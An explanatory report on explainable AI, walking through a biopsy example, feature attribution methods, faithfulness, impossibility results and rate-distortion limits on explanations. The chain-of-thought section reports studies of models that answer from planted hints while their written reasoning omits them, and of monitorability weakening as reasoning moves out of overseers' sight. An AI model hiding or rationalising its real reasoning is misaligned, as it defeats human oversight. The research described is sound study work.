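# Reporting an AI model's reasons, uncertainty and bias to the people who decide

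## The model, the interpreter and the person who decides

Machine-learning models supply information for many decisions that people still make themselves. Loan officers look at a predicted chance of repayment, content moderators at a list of suspect reviews, and physicians at a risk score. The person who decides can rarely inspect the model and would seldom have time to. Something has to turn the model's output and workings into a message short enough to use. This report calls it the interpreter, and it may be a software method, a second model, the model itself or a human analyst. The decision-maker is the person who receives the message and chooses what to do. An explanation is a message about how a model reached an output or how it behaves in general, and the research field that studies such messages is called explainable AI.

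*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as communication between three parties. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) receives an input and makes a prediction. An explainer receives the input, the prediction and sometimes the numbers the classifier computed along the way, and composes a message for a layperson. The explainer and the layperson can each be a human or a machine. The layperson's only job is to work out from the message what the classifier predicted. A physician's job is different, because she normally has the prediction already and wants to know what to do about it. The words "nodule" and "smoker" might let anyone guess that a lung model gave a high score without helping a physician decide whether to believe that score.

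### A biopsy decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy, an invasive procedure that would show whether her patient has a disease. A computer-vision model has processed the patient's chest radiograph and returned a risk score. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed value ε between 0 and 1 for no biopsy, since nobody then learns whether the disease was there. If she puts the probability of disease at p, a biopsy is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, so she should order one when p is above ε. Guo and colleagues set ε at 0.5 for demonstration. The scheme is crude, because a missed disease and a healthy patient sent home get the same value, but it shows that a message changes her action only if it moves p from one side of ε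 to the other.

Suppose the score is 0.62. Taken at face value, that means a biopsy, but three things she might learn could change her mind.

It helps a clinician to know why the score is high. Suppose most of it comes from a shadow in the upper left lung. If she knows that the shadow is a scar from an old operation, and the model never received the surgical history, she has good grounds to lower p. Guo and colleagues allow for this situation, in which a clinician can observe features of the patient that the model lacks. Without the reason, she could not tell whether the score already took account of what she knew.

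She might also learn how uncertain the score is. A score of 0.62 could rest on thousands of earlier patients with similar radiographs, of whom about 62 in every 100 had the disease, or it could come from an unusual radiograph with few counterparts in the model's training data. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur, and she can't tell from the score alone whether the model is well calibrated. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) count four places where uncertainty enters a decision like hers: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human who reads the result. The interpreter can therefore add its own errors to the model's. They also observe that traditional explanation methods often leave uncertainty out.

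Finally, the model may err more for patients like this one. A difference between groups in a model's outcomes or error rates is called a group disparity, and it is mainly what people mean when they call a model biased. Suppose 0.62 is about right for patients overall, but only 45 in 100 women under forty with that score have the disease. For a patient in that group, p falls to roughly 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the better choice is to hold off, but no one could have learned this from her radiograph or her score.

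### What there is to explain

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes a list of features (age, blood values, the brightness of each pixel in an image) and returns an output, such as a category, a number or a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, internal numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. The output often looks like a probability but isn't one. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a system they built at Duke University's hospital around a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units. Every hour it scores adult patients for sepsis, a severe infection that can lead to organ failure, and it displays scores above 60% in red. At that threshold, only about one flagged patient in five had sepsis (a positive predictive value of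 20%), so a physician who read the score as a 60% chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input pushed an output up or down. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that feature attribution was the most common technique. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate the literature.

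Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain a model's score for one radiograph, LIME divides the image into patches, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The explanation consists of the weights for a small fixed number of patches. For text, LIME uses single words instead of patches. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check that list against her medical knowledge. The choice of patches or words limits what an explanation can include. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no combination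 of patches can express that reason.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a base value, the output to expect when none of the features is known, and assigns each feature a contribution so that the total comes out exactly:

score = base value + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M

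An invented example shows where the contributions come from. Suppose the average score over all patients is 0.20 and the model uses only two features, a nodule and a history of smoking. The expected score is 0.40 for patients with a nodule, 0.25 for patients who smoked, and 0.62 for patients with both. If the nodule enters first, it accounts for 0.20 of the rise and smoking for the remaining 0.22. If smoking enters first, it accounts for only 0.05 and the nodule for 0.37. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives the nodule 0.285 and smoking 0.135. Added to the average score of 0.20, these contributions give 0.62. They don't show that smoking hardly matters in a patient without a nodule. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice the software estimates the contributions.

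Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, raise a different problem because their internal calculations are hard to interpret. They take in text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in between they work with long lists of numbers called activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) puts these in the billions and calls them notoriously difficult to interpret. Researchers have tools for breaking them down, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the results as still "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". Anthropic makes the Claude models, so this is a developer's view of its own tools.

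Many language models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for programmers, describes text in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons what does not work. The model generates this text token by token as further output. It is not a record of the activations, and researchers have to test whether it matches the computation behind the answer. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per answer. Users of either company's models never see the raw text, and at most they read an interpreter's summary of it. OpenAI's summary is optional. Anthropic's is written by a different model, and its newer models return no reasoning text by default.

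### One output, the whole model, and models that need no interpreter

Bhatt and colleagues call explanations of a single output local and explanations of the model as a whole global. The list of flu symptoms is local, while a ranking of symptoms by their weight across all patients would be global. Neither can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters a great deal overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. The Sepsis Watch team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for front-line staff, laid out somewhat like a drug label, that describes the model in general rather than its output for any particular patient. It gives the model's accuracy on past patients and warns against use in intensive care, where the team had neither trained nor evaluated it. It also states plainly that the model provides no rationale for high scores.

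The physician deciding on a biopsy needs information about both the individual score and the whole model. An explanation of why the score is high covers only that score. To learn whether the model errs more often for some patients, the physician needs results from many patients, because a single patient has no error rate. Each score has its own uncertainty, but only a record of many scores can show whether the stated uncertainty is reliable.

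Some models are simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a model that predicts reoffending using three rules about age and the number of past crimes. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. Anyone can follow the three rules from start to finish, and as Lundberg and Lee put it, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model needs an explanation produced afterwards, usually by a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues against relying on these explanations in high-stakes decisions because the imitation can misdescribe the original. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually did, and a readable model is faithful by construction because it is its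 own explanation.

Sendak and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. They note that physicians act every day on laboratory tests they could not explain, and trust them because regulators make sure the tests are reliable. The team made no deliberate effort to explain the sepsis model, partly because regulations promote the same treatment whatever the cause of the sepsis. That argument is reasonable for sepsis but weaker for the biopsy, where the physician may know something about the shadow on the lung that would change her decision. Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to the biopsy, because it works best on data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images and that readability is much harder to define for them, although she thinks some of it can be built in. A model that scores radiographs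 will probably still need an interpreter.

### What each interpreter has access to

Attribution software uses the model's input and output, and can usually rerun the model on altered inputs. LIME needs nothing more, so it works on any model. Other attribution methods also use the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. None of these methods has access to the surgical history or anything else about the patient that is missing from the features, and none can tell from the information it uses whether the score is right.

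A second language model can have much deeper access if it is trained to read the first model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues train an Activation Oracle, a language model whose prompt includes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English, such as whether a statement is true. It answers in words. Anthropic trains a copy of a model to translate an activation into text without being asked a question. Other interpreters have only text to work from. The model that summarises Claude's reasoning, for example, has no access to anything the written reasoning omits.

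The model is the easiest interpreter to consult, since a user can just ask it. It has computed all the relevant activations, but it may not be able to describe them, just as a person may be unable to describe how they recognise a face. Developers may also restrict such requests. Anthropic says that on several recent Claude models, asking for the internal reasoning to be set out in the answer might lead to a refusal.

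Human analysts usually see less of the model than other interpreters do, but more of the situation. At Duke, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the Sepsis Watch application on an iPad, reviews the patients at risk, and phones the risk category to the emergency physician, who does not see the interface. The nurse sees the score and the clinical information beside it, and knows how the hospital works, but cannot see the network's internals and has no authority to diagnose. Elsewhere the analyst is more often a technician. Bhatt and colleagues found that machine-learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations, which they used to check and debug their own models. They also found that some organisations had human experts evaluate an explanation before presenting it to users.

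### Why every usable message leaves something out

None of these interpreters can pass on everything. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and Rudin adds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A complete description of a network that reads radiographs would contain millions of numbers or more. Even a full feature attribution can be too long to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even one who can inspect every weight. Translation into English does not remove the difficulty, because Anthropic's method produces hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads.

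The person who decides can be given too much information. Before the health system adopted Sepsis Watch, it tried an automatic sepsis alert in its electronic records. The alert fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The nurse's telephone call was a response to that failure. It reduces a patient's entire record, and everything the network computed from it, to a risk category and a short conversation.

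So the interpreter has to choose what to leave out, and how much an omission matters depends on the decision. In the biopsy case, with a score of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.5, the physician loses nothing if the message omits a feature that contributed 0.01 to the score. But if it omits that only 45 out of 100 similar patients with a score of 0.62 have the disease, she orders a biopsy she would not otherwise have ordered.

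## Whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can leave things out and still be accurate about what it includes, but it can also clearly describe something the model never did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They complain that researchers often confuse the two. Suppose developers train a text generator on explanations people have written, then use it to supply reasons for another model's outputs. The generator learns to write what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to what the other model computed.

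Simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output from the explanation. Researchers can measure it by showing people the input and the explanation, but not the model, and asking them to guess the model's output. Treviso and Martins's guessing game works similarly. An explanation can pass such a test without being faithful to the model. For example, a physician who reads that a radiograph came from the cancer ward may correctly guess that the model gave it a high score, even if the model never received the name of the ward.

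### A true explanation and a false one

A complete list of a network's parameters, together with every multiplication and addition it performed on one radiograph, is a perfectly faithful explanation of the score. Another computer could reproduce the score from it. But the physician would find nothing in it to convince her, and even if she could work through the arithmetic, she would only get the 0.62 she already had.

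In the opposite case, an explanation is plausible but false to the model. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. Suppose a text generator trained on radiologists' reports accompanies this network and writes "patchy shadowing in the right lower lung" whenever the score is high. Physicians accept the sentence because a colleague might have written it, and they can even predict the score from it. But it is false as an explanation of the score, and the error will matter when the hospital replaces its machines. Rudin notes that new equipment can make the accuracy of such a model drop substantially, and physicians could not tell from the sentence that this was a risk. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who mistakes a plausible account of a reoffending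 score for the model's real reasoning, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they follow the model more often when it is right. The highlights improve users' decisions but give a false account of why the model answered as it did. Asking people to rate faithfulness doesn't work either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

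Researchers therefore test explanations against the model. In a common test, they erase the inputs the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If an explanation attributes most of the 0.62 to a shadow in the upper left lung, greying out the shadow should lower the score. The test assumes each part of the input contributes independently, and it can mislead when that is false. If a radiograph has two shadows and either is enough for a high score, greying out one changes nothing, although the model uses both.

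Faithfulness is also harder to check when one explanation is built from another. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had language models turn tables of SHAP contributions into short narratives, then checked the narratives against the tables. They acknowledge that this measures faithfulness to the model being explained only if the tables are themselves faithful to it.

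### Rudin's argument against explaining complex models

Rudin holds that only the model itself can be a completely faithful explanation, which would mean that any simpler account is wrong somewhere. She does not think people should accept that risk when someone's health or liberty depends on the decision, so she argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read.

She is right about explanations of a whole model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it must differ from the model on some inputs. But an explanation of a single output can be short, incomplete and true. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement "With the shadow greyed out, the score is 0.30" by running the model once. The statement's weakness is that it doesn't tell the physician what the model will do with the next patient's shadow.

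An explanation that is sometimes wrong may still be usable, depending on where the errors fall. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who can't tell which tenth is wrong can't rely on any of it, and so can't trust the model. The last step doesn't follow, since a hospital can check the model's record on past patients without explaining any of its scores. As for relying on the explanations, 100 of every 1,000 patients would get a wrong one, and 200 might have scores close enough to 0.5 for a reason to change the decision. If only 5 of the wrong explanations concern those 200 patients, the physician receives a wrong explanation in 2.5% of the cases that matter. If all 100 do, she receives one in half of them. Overall agreement is 90% either way, so she can't tell from that figure which situation she is in.

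In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find. They proposed grading how faithful a method is by task, by model or by region of the input, so that a user would know when it is faithful enough. They left developing the measures as a challenge to the field.

Rudin also describes an error that agreement rates cannot detect. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation could match a model's outputs fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black, even though the model does not use race. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to the scores from the COMPAS tool and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would rather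 call such imitations "summaries of predictions". The imitation could be wrong about the reason for every defendant, so the error cannot be excused on the grounds that it might affect only unimportant cases. Checking for it would require inspecting the tool or rerunning it on altered inputs, and both are difficult when the tool is proprietary.

Her conclusion also requires that a readable model exists and is about as accurate as the black box. There is good evidence for this when the data are tables of meaningful features. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, readable models did just as well. She also conjectures that this holds more generally, because a finite set of data often allows many different models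 of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one.

Images are harder, but Rudin and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. A user can see which parts it matched, but not how it calculated each similarity score. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold such a design to the same tests as any other explanation. Researchers once regarded attention, a mechanism that weights the words a network draws on, as readable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

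Rudin's proposed rule is milder than her title. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box where a readable model with the same performance exists. A weaker alternative would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. The reporting rule seems the most workable, since a company can run a comparison but would struggle to prove that no such model exists.

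### Why attribution methods disagree

A user who keeps the complex model can choose from several attribution methods, which often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

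The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One measure was the share of top features that two methods had in common, and a stricter one counted only the features that both methods ranked in the same position. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure for the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which use gradients to score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

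Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the earlier invented example, SHAP gave the nodule 0.285 and smoking 0.135. Another method, occlusion, removes one feature at a time from the full case. The score drops from 0.62 to 0.25 without the nodule and to 0.40 without smoking, so occlusion gives the nodule 0.37 and smoking 0.22. A gradient could give a third answer. If the score climbs until a nodule reaches 8 millimetres and then levels off, the gradient for a 12-millimetre nodule is zero, even though the score would fall sharply without the nodule.

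*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple weighted sum to the model around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they count as nearby and in how they measure the error of the fit. The paper proves that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model. If the model is itself a weighted sum, that error is zero and the problem disappears. Otherwise, nobody can name the best method before deciding which changes to the input matter. Practitioners seldom choose on that basis. When Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve disagreements between explanations, in 86% of the responses people described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

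### What the impossibility theorems prove

The physician might read a large positive contribution from the nodule as a sign that a larger nodule would have raised the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that she can't safely do so. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near one input, for example that its output rises with a feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any attribution method that is complete and linear, the theorem states:

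specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

An invented model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. It uses only the diameter of the nodule, and it gives a patient with a 12-millimetre nodule a score of 0.62, against an average of 0.20. Completeness requires the diameter's contribution to be the difference, 0.42. In one such model, the score might rise from 0.52 at 10 millimetres to 0.72 at 14, while in another it falls from 0.72 to 0.52. Suitable scores at other diameters can bring both averages to 0.20, and then the physician reads +0.42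 in either case. The proof constructs a pair like this for any two behaviours the physician might want to tell apart.

The theorem assumes that the base value draws on some cases outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in a chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and their attributions are reliable. Because the result concerns worst cases, it doesn't show that the attribution for any particular network is misleading, and ordinary training might produce only well-behaved networks.

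Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images. They altered features, recorded how trained networks responded, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted those responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

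They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times. Their example is a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would show whether changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. The same formula gives five runs for one feature. A physician who asks about a single measurement can therefore get a dependable answer from a few runs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features asked about together.

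*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to more kinds of explanation. Günther and colleagues start with all the models that a user considers possible, rule out those that would have given this patient a different score, and then rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is informative if the second step narrows down what the model could predict for a random sample of other patients. With no limit on the model's complexity, SHAP fails this test for decision trees, while gradients and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to an input that would reverse the output) fail it for smooth functions. All of them pass once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that a tree has few levels. This supports Rudin's suspicion of explanations for complex models, but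 Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation could become informative if the interpreter also reported how stable the model's output is around that input.

### When a language model writes down its own reasons

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning is not necessarily the cause of its answer, though readers may assume it is. According to the summary of their finding in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), a model can base its answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then use the written reasoning to rationalise it.

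Later researchers plant such cues on purpose. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, where C is a random option the model did not choose the first time. They look only at the questions on which the model switches to C, and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the model switches on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 60, it has disclosed the hint 30% of the time. A comment in a patient's file that the referring doctor suspects cancer could have the same effect. If the model adopts that opinion but writes only about the shadow on the lung, the physician will think she has two independent opinions when she has one.

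How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a user would have learned very little from an average over both kinds.

A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its reasoning was unfaithful. A model may change its answer between attempts and choose the hinted one by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence it, so searching for mentions of the hint can mislead in both directions. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, object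 that the existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than what happened inside the model.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after a mistake that should have changed it, the model was probably not relying on the text. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and on most tasks the larger and more capable models were less faithful. These results are for models from 2023. *Lie to Me* describes a later comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although the comparison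 used only hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

Much of the recent work is about monitorability, meaning how reliably an overseer who reads a model's reasoning and watches its actions can catch it doing something undesirable. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible reasons for concern. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally include the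 reasoning in what they grade. Models may also come to do more of their reasoning in their activations, without writing it down.

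## How much an explanation can leave out

An explanation can be faithful in everything it includes and still mislead by what it omits. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study how messages are recorded and transmitted, can be used to measure how much is lost when a message is shortened. Its results concern ideal codes rather than sentences a physician could read, but they give the exact trade-off between length and error.

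### Bits and errors

Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain that a message gives one bit of information each time it rules out half of the probability, so the answer to a yes/no question with even odds gives one bit. Lossless compression keeps every bit so that the reader can rebuild the original exactly. A usable explanation has to work like lossy compression, which drops some bits and tolerates errors.

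The rate is how many bits of information the message keeps about the original. The distortion is the average error made by someone who has only the message. The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest rate that keeps the distortion at or below D. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) also uses the inverse of this function, which gives the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits. The inverse suits a decision-maker who has only a minute to read.

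Suppose a model sorts patients into "biopsy" and "no biopsy", half in each group, and the distortion is the share of patients for whom the reader ends up with the wrong answer. Then, for D up to one half:

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

Before the message arrives, the reader has one bit of uncertainty about each patient. If she will be wrong with probability D afterwards, H(D) bits of uncertainty remain, and the message only has to supply the difference. At D = 0.11, H(D) is almost exactly 0.5, so a report on 1,000 patients needs about 500 bits if the hospital can accept 110 wrong answers, compared with 1,000 bits for a perfect report. Sending 500 answers and letting the reader toss a coin for the others would produce about 250 wrong answers. Reaching 110 takes a code that covers many patients at once, so it can't be used to send half a bit about one patient.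 The first errors accepted shorten the report the most. Accepting 1% of wrong answers cuts it by 8%, and accepting 5% cuts it by 29%.

### A guessing game with short messages

Treviso and Martins measured a similar trade-off in words. In their guessing game, the explainer's message is a few words from a text, without their order, from which the layperson guesses the classifier's label. They score the explainer by its communication success rate:

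success rate = texts on which the guess matches the classifier's output ÷ all texts

A layperson reads a message about a classifier's decision and tries to guess that decision. The guess succeeds if it matches the classifier's output, even when the output is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a hostile film review for a friendly one, a good message leads the layperson to the same mistake. In terms of rate-distortion theory, the number of words in the message corresponds to the rate, and one minus the success rate is a distortion.

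In most of the tests, the layperson was a simple program that added up a weight for each word. The texts were film reviews, business reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the classifier had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On one set of film reviews, ten random words gave a success rate of 67%, ten words chosen by their gradients gave 86%, and the ten words that the classifier's attention mechanism weighted most heavily gave 93%. For business reviews, the figures were 58%, 71% and 81%.

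The success rate rose with message length up to a point, then fell. A layperson who receives the whole review judges it independently, because the message no longer shows which words mattered to the classifier.

If an explainer and a layperson could plan together, they could succeed at the game every time without explaining anything. A yes/no output carries at most one bit, so they might simply agree that "film" means yes and "actor" means no. Treviso and Martins guarded against such codes when they trained an explainer and a machine layperson together. They barred very common words and, by the end of training, let the explainer see the classifier's output only 20% of the time.

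Treviso and Martins then gave the resulting messages to people. On film reviews, where the messages averaged 2.7 words, people matched the classifier 96.75% of the time, and no other explainer got them above 90%. On sentence pairs, the machine layperson that had trained with the explainer succeeded 93.5% of the time, but people succeeded only 58% of the time, less often than with any other method compared. Treviso and Martins concluded that this task needs more sophisticated explainers. I think the two programs had probably come to share associations that people lack.

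### A short list that reverses the decision

Suppose a lender's model adds up ten attributions and approves a loan when the total is above zero. For one applicant, income contributes +1.2, existing debts −0.9 and long employment +0.5. Seven minor features, such as a recent change of address, contribute −0.15 each. The interpreter reports the three largest.

Top three: 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = +0.8

Other seven: 7 × (−0.15) = −1.05

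Full total: 0.8 − 1.05 = −0.25

The model refuses the loan, but a loan officer who adds up the short list would expect it to approve, because the list's total is off by 1.05 and has the wrong sign. The list still looks fairly complete by a common measure. Ignoring signs, the ten attributions add up to 3.65, and the top three account for 2.6 of that, or 71%. Their share is 94% if the attributions are squared before they are added, which gives large ones extra weight.

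Adding factors to the list in order of size corrects the total slowly. With eight entries the total is still +0.05, and only the ninth takes it below zero. A better message has four lines: the three large attributions and "seven smaller factors, together −1.05". It gives the exact total and leaves out only how the −1.05 is divided among the seven.

An even shorter message, "debts, −0.9", also points to the right decision. But suppose the officer knows that the applicant has since paid off the debts, and that having no debts contributes zero. She can work out from the four-line message that the total would rise to +0.65, enough for approval, but she can't tell from the single line whether anything else would prevent approval. Whether a message is good enough therefore depends on the distortion measure, which has to count the errors that would matter to the person using the message. Prystawski,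 Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, make the general point that some bits are more important than others for any given task, and that the distortion function determines which ones to keep.

Their simulations also show that a little information can be worse than none. In chains of simulated learners, each one made a single observation, updated its belief about some unknown probabilities and passed a compressed version to the next. After twenty generations, learners in chains that passed on two or three bits had less accurate beliefs than those in chains that passed on nothing. A compressed belief could seem well supported but be centred on the wrong values, and the next learner then needed extra evidence to correct it. The simulated learners took every message at face value, which a loan officer doesn't have to do. But the top-three list could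 still do similar harm by giving the officer a false reason to overturn the refusal.

### Finding the few inputs that matter

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, turned this way of thinking into an attribution method. They keep some of the inputs, fill in the rest at random and check how far the model's score moves. If S is the set of inputs they keep, the distortion is:

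D(S) = average of ½ × (original score − score with the other inputs randomised)²

The rate is the number of inputs in S, not a number of bits. The best explanation for a given tolerance is the smallest set whose distortion stays within that tolerance. For the radiograph with a score of 0.62, the method would search for the smallest group of pixels that keeps the score near 0.62 whatever fills the rest of the image.

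The squared error is convenient, but it ignores whether the score crosses the physician's threshold of 0.5. A random filling that lowers the score to 0.48 and one that raises it to 0.76 both add 0.0098 to the average, although only the first puts the score below her threshold. The result also depends on how the random values are chosen. Macdonald and colleagues drew them from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training images, and the filled-in images may not resemble any radiograph the network has processed.

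Trying every set of pixels would take far too long, so they relaxed the problem. Each pixel gets a relevance between 0 and 1, and the method blends the original pixel with random noise in that proportion. It then adjusts all the relevances together to make this sum as small as possible:

distortion + λ × total relevance

The number λ sets the penalty for length. Raising it produces a sparser map, with fewer highlighted pixels, but a less accurate one. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) instead fixes the total relevance in advance and minimises the error, which is more natural when the reader can take in only a limited amount. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, extended the method to audio and to simulations of urban environments.

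To compare methods, Macdonald and colleagues started from a random image, restored the original pixels in each method's order of importance and recorded how quickly the score returned. They used 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 photographs, and the other methods included LIME and SHAP. On the digits, their method reduced the distortion fastest. On the photographs, it was fastest for the first few pixels, but other methods did better once many pixels had been restored. That is a reasonable result for a method built to find short explanations, though the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises.

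### Why nobody can promise the shortest explanation

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proved that the exact problem is extremely hard for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A set of inputs is δ-relevant if fixing those inputs and choosing the others at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. With δ = 0.95, a reader who knows only the inputs in the set can predict the output correctly for at least 95% of the possible combinations of the other inputs.

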